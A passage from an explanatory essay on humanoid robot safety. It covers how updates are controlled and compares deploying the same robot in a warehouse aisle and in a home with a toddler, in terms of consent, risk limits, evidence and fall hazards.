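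- If it changes only the learned controller, engineers replay recorded situations, then run the new version on a few robots at the previous stage.
- If it changes neither, for example because it only corrects a spelling mistake on the screen, a note of the new version is enough.

The manufacturer should not be able to install an update without the employer's agreement, except to fix an urgent fault. Even then, the robot can stay behind a barrier until somebody has checked the new version.

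### One humanoid, two places

Two companies might want to use the same model of humanoid robot, which is of average size for a humanoid (163 cm tall and 66 kg) and has a learned controller and a learned detector for people. One company wants it to carry bins along a warehouse aisle where trained staff also work. The other wants it to tidy the living room of a family with a two-year-old.

| Step | Warehouse aisle | Home with a toddler |
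|---|---|---|
| Consent | Staff can agree, if they can refuse without losing pay | The toddler cannot agree, and the parents get most of the benefit |
| Limit on risk of death | At most 1 in 1,000 per year, preferably far less | At most 1 in 10,000 per year, preferably far less |
| Evidence | Hours behind a barrier in the same aisle | No comparable hours |
| Contact and falls | People can keep their distance | The robot can reach most of the room if it falls |
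| Instructions | A fixed list of jobs | Anything a family member asks for |
| Supervision | A shift manager and trained colleagues | Often nobody |
| European law | The Machinery Regulation applies | The regulation may not apply |

The first difference is that the company can get its staff's consent, but the family cannot get a toddler's. The home robot would therefore have to be very safe or benefit the child in some particular way, which tidying up does not do.

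If the toddler is near the robot for four hours a day, or 1,460 hours a year, HSE's limit for the public comes to a risk of death of about 7 in 100 million per hour, roughly a seventh of the limit for a full-time packer. Proving from experience alone that the robot meets this limit would take about 44 million hours near toddlers without a death. If the robot only just met the limit, about three children would die in that time. Such an experiment would violate Van de Poel's conditions, so the evidence would have to come from the robot's design and from tests with dummies.

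At the step on contact and falls, the warehouse has a solution that the home lacks. The company can have people and the robot take turns in the aisle. A scanner at each end detects anyone who enters, and the robot sits down before they come within 3 metres, the distance that Brooks advises people to keep from a walking humanoid. This slows the work, but each person is in the aisle for only a minute or two.

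In a living room of 4 by 5 metres, a robot in the middle is never more than 3.2 metres from anyone. If it sat down whenever the toddler was within 3 metres, it would hardly ever get up while the child was in the room. If it stayed standing, it could fall on the child, and it would still weigh 66 kg even with a soft covering and a gentle grip. The parents could let it work only while the toddler is asleep behind a closed door, but then a barrier would again separate the robot from the child.

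The two cases also differ in the instructions the robot receives. In the warehouse, the robot can take its jobs from the stock system and ignore spoken requests, and the company can keep chemicals out of the aisle. In the home, a request to "put everything on the low shelf" may put a bottle of pills within a child's reach. Parents can lock the medicine cupboard, but they may miss other hazards, such as a button battery under the sofa.

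Neither company can prove from operating hours that its robot hardly ever kills anyone. Both robots depend on a learned detector that may miss somebody, and ISO has not yet published its standard for industrial robots that can fall, which would not cover the home anyway. The warehouse can deal with these problems by starting with the robot behind a barrier, then letting in a few volunteers, and going back a stage if the robot makes too many dangerous movements. The home has no equivalent first stage with the toddler present, because the child is within reach from the start.
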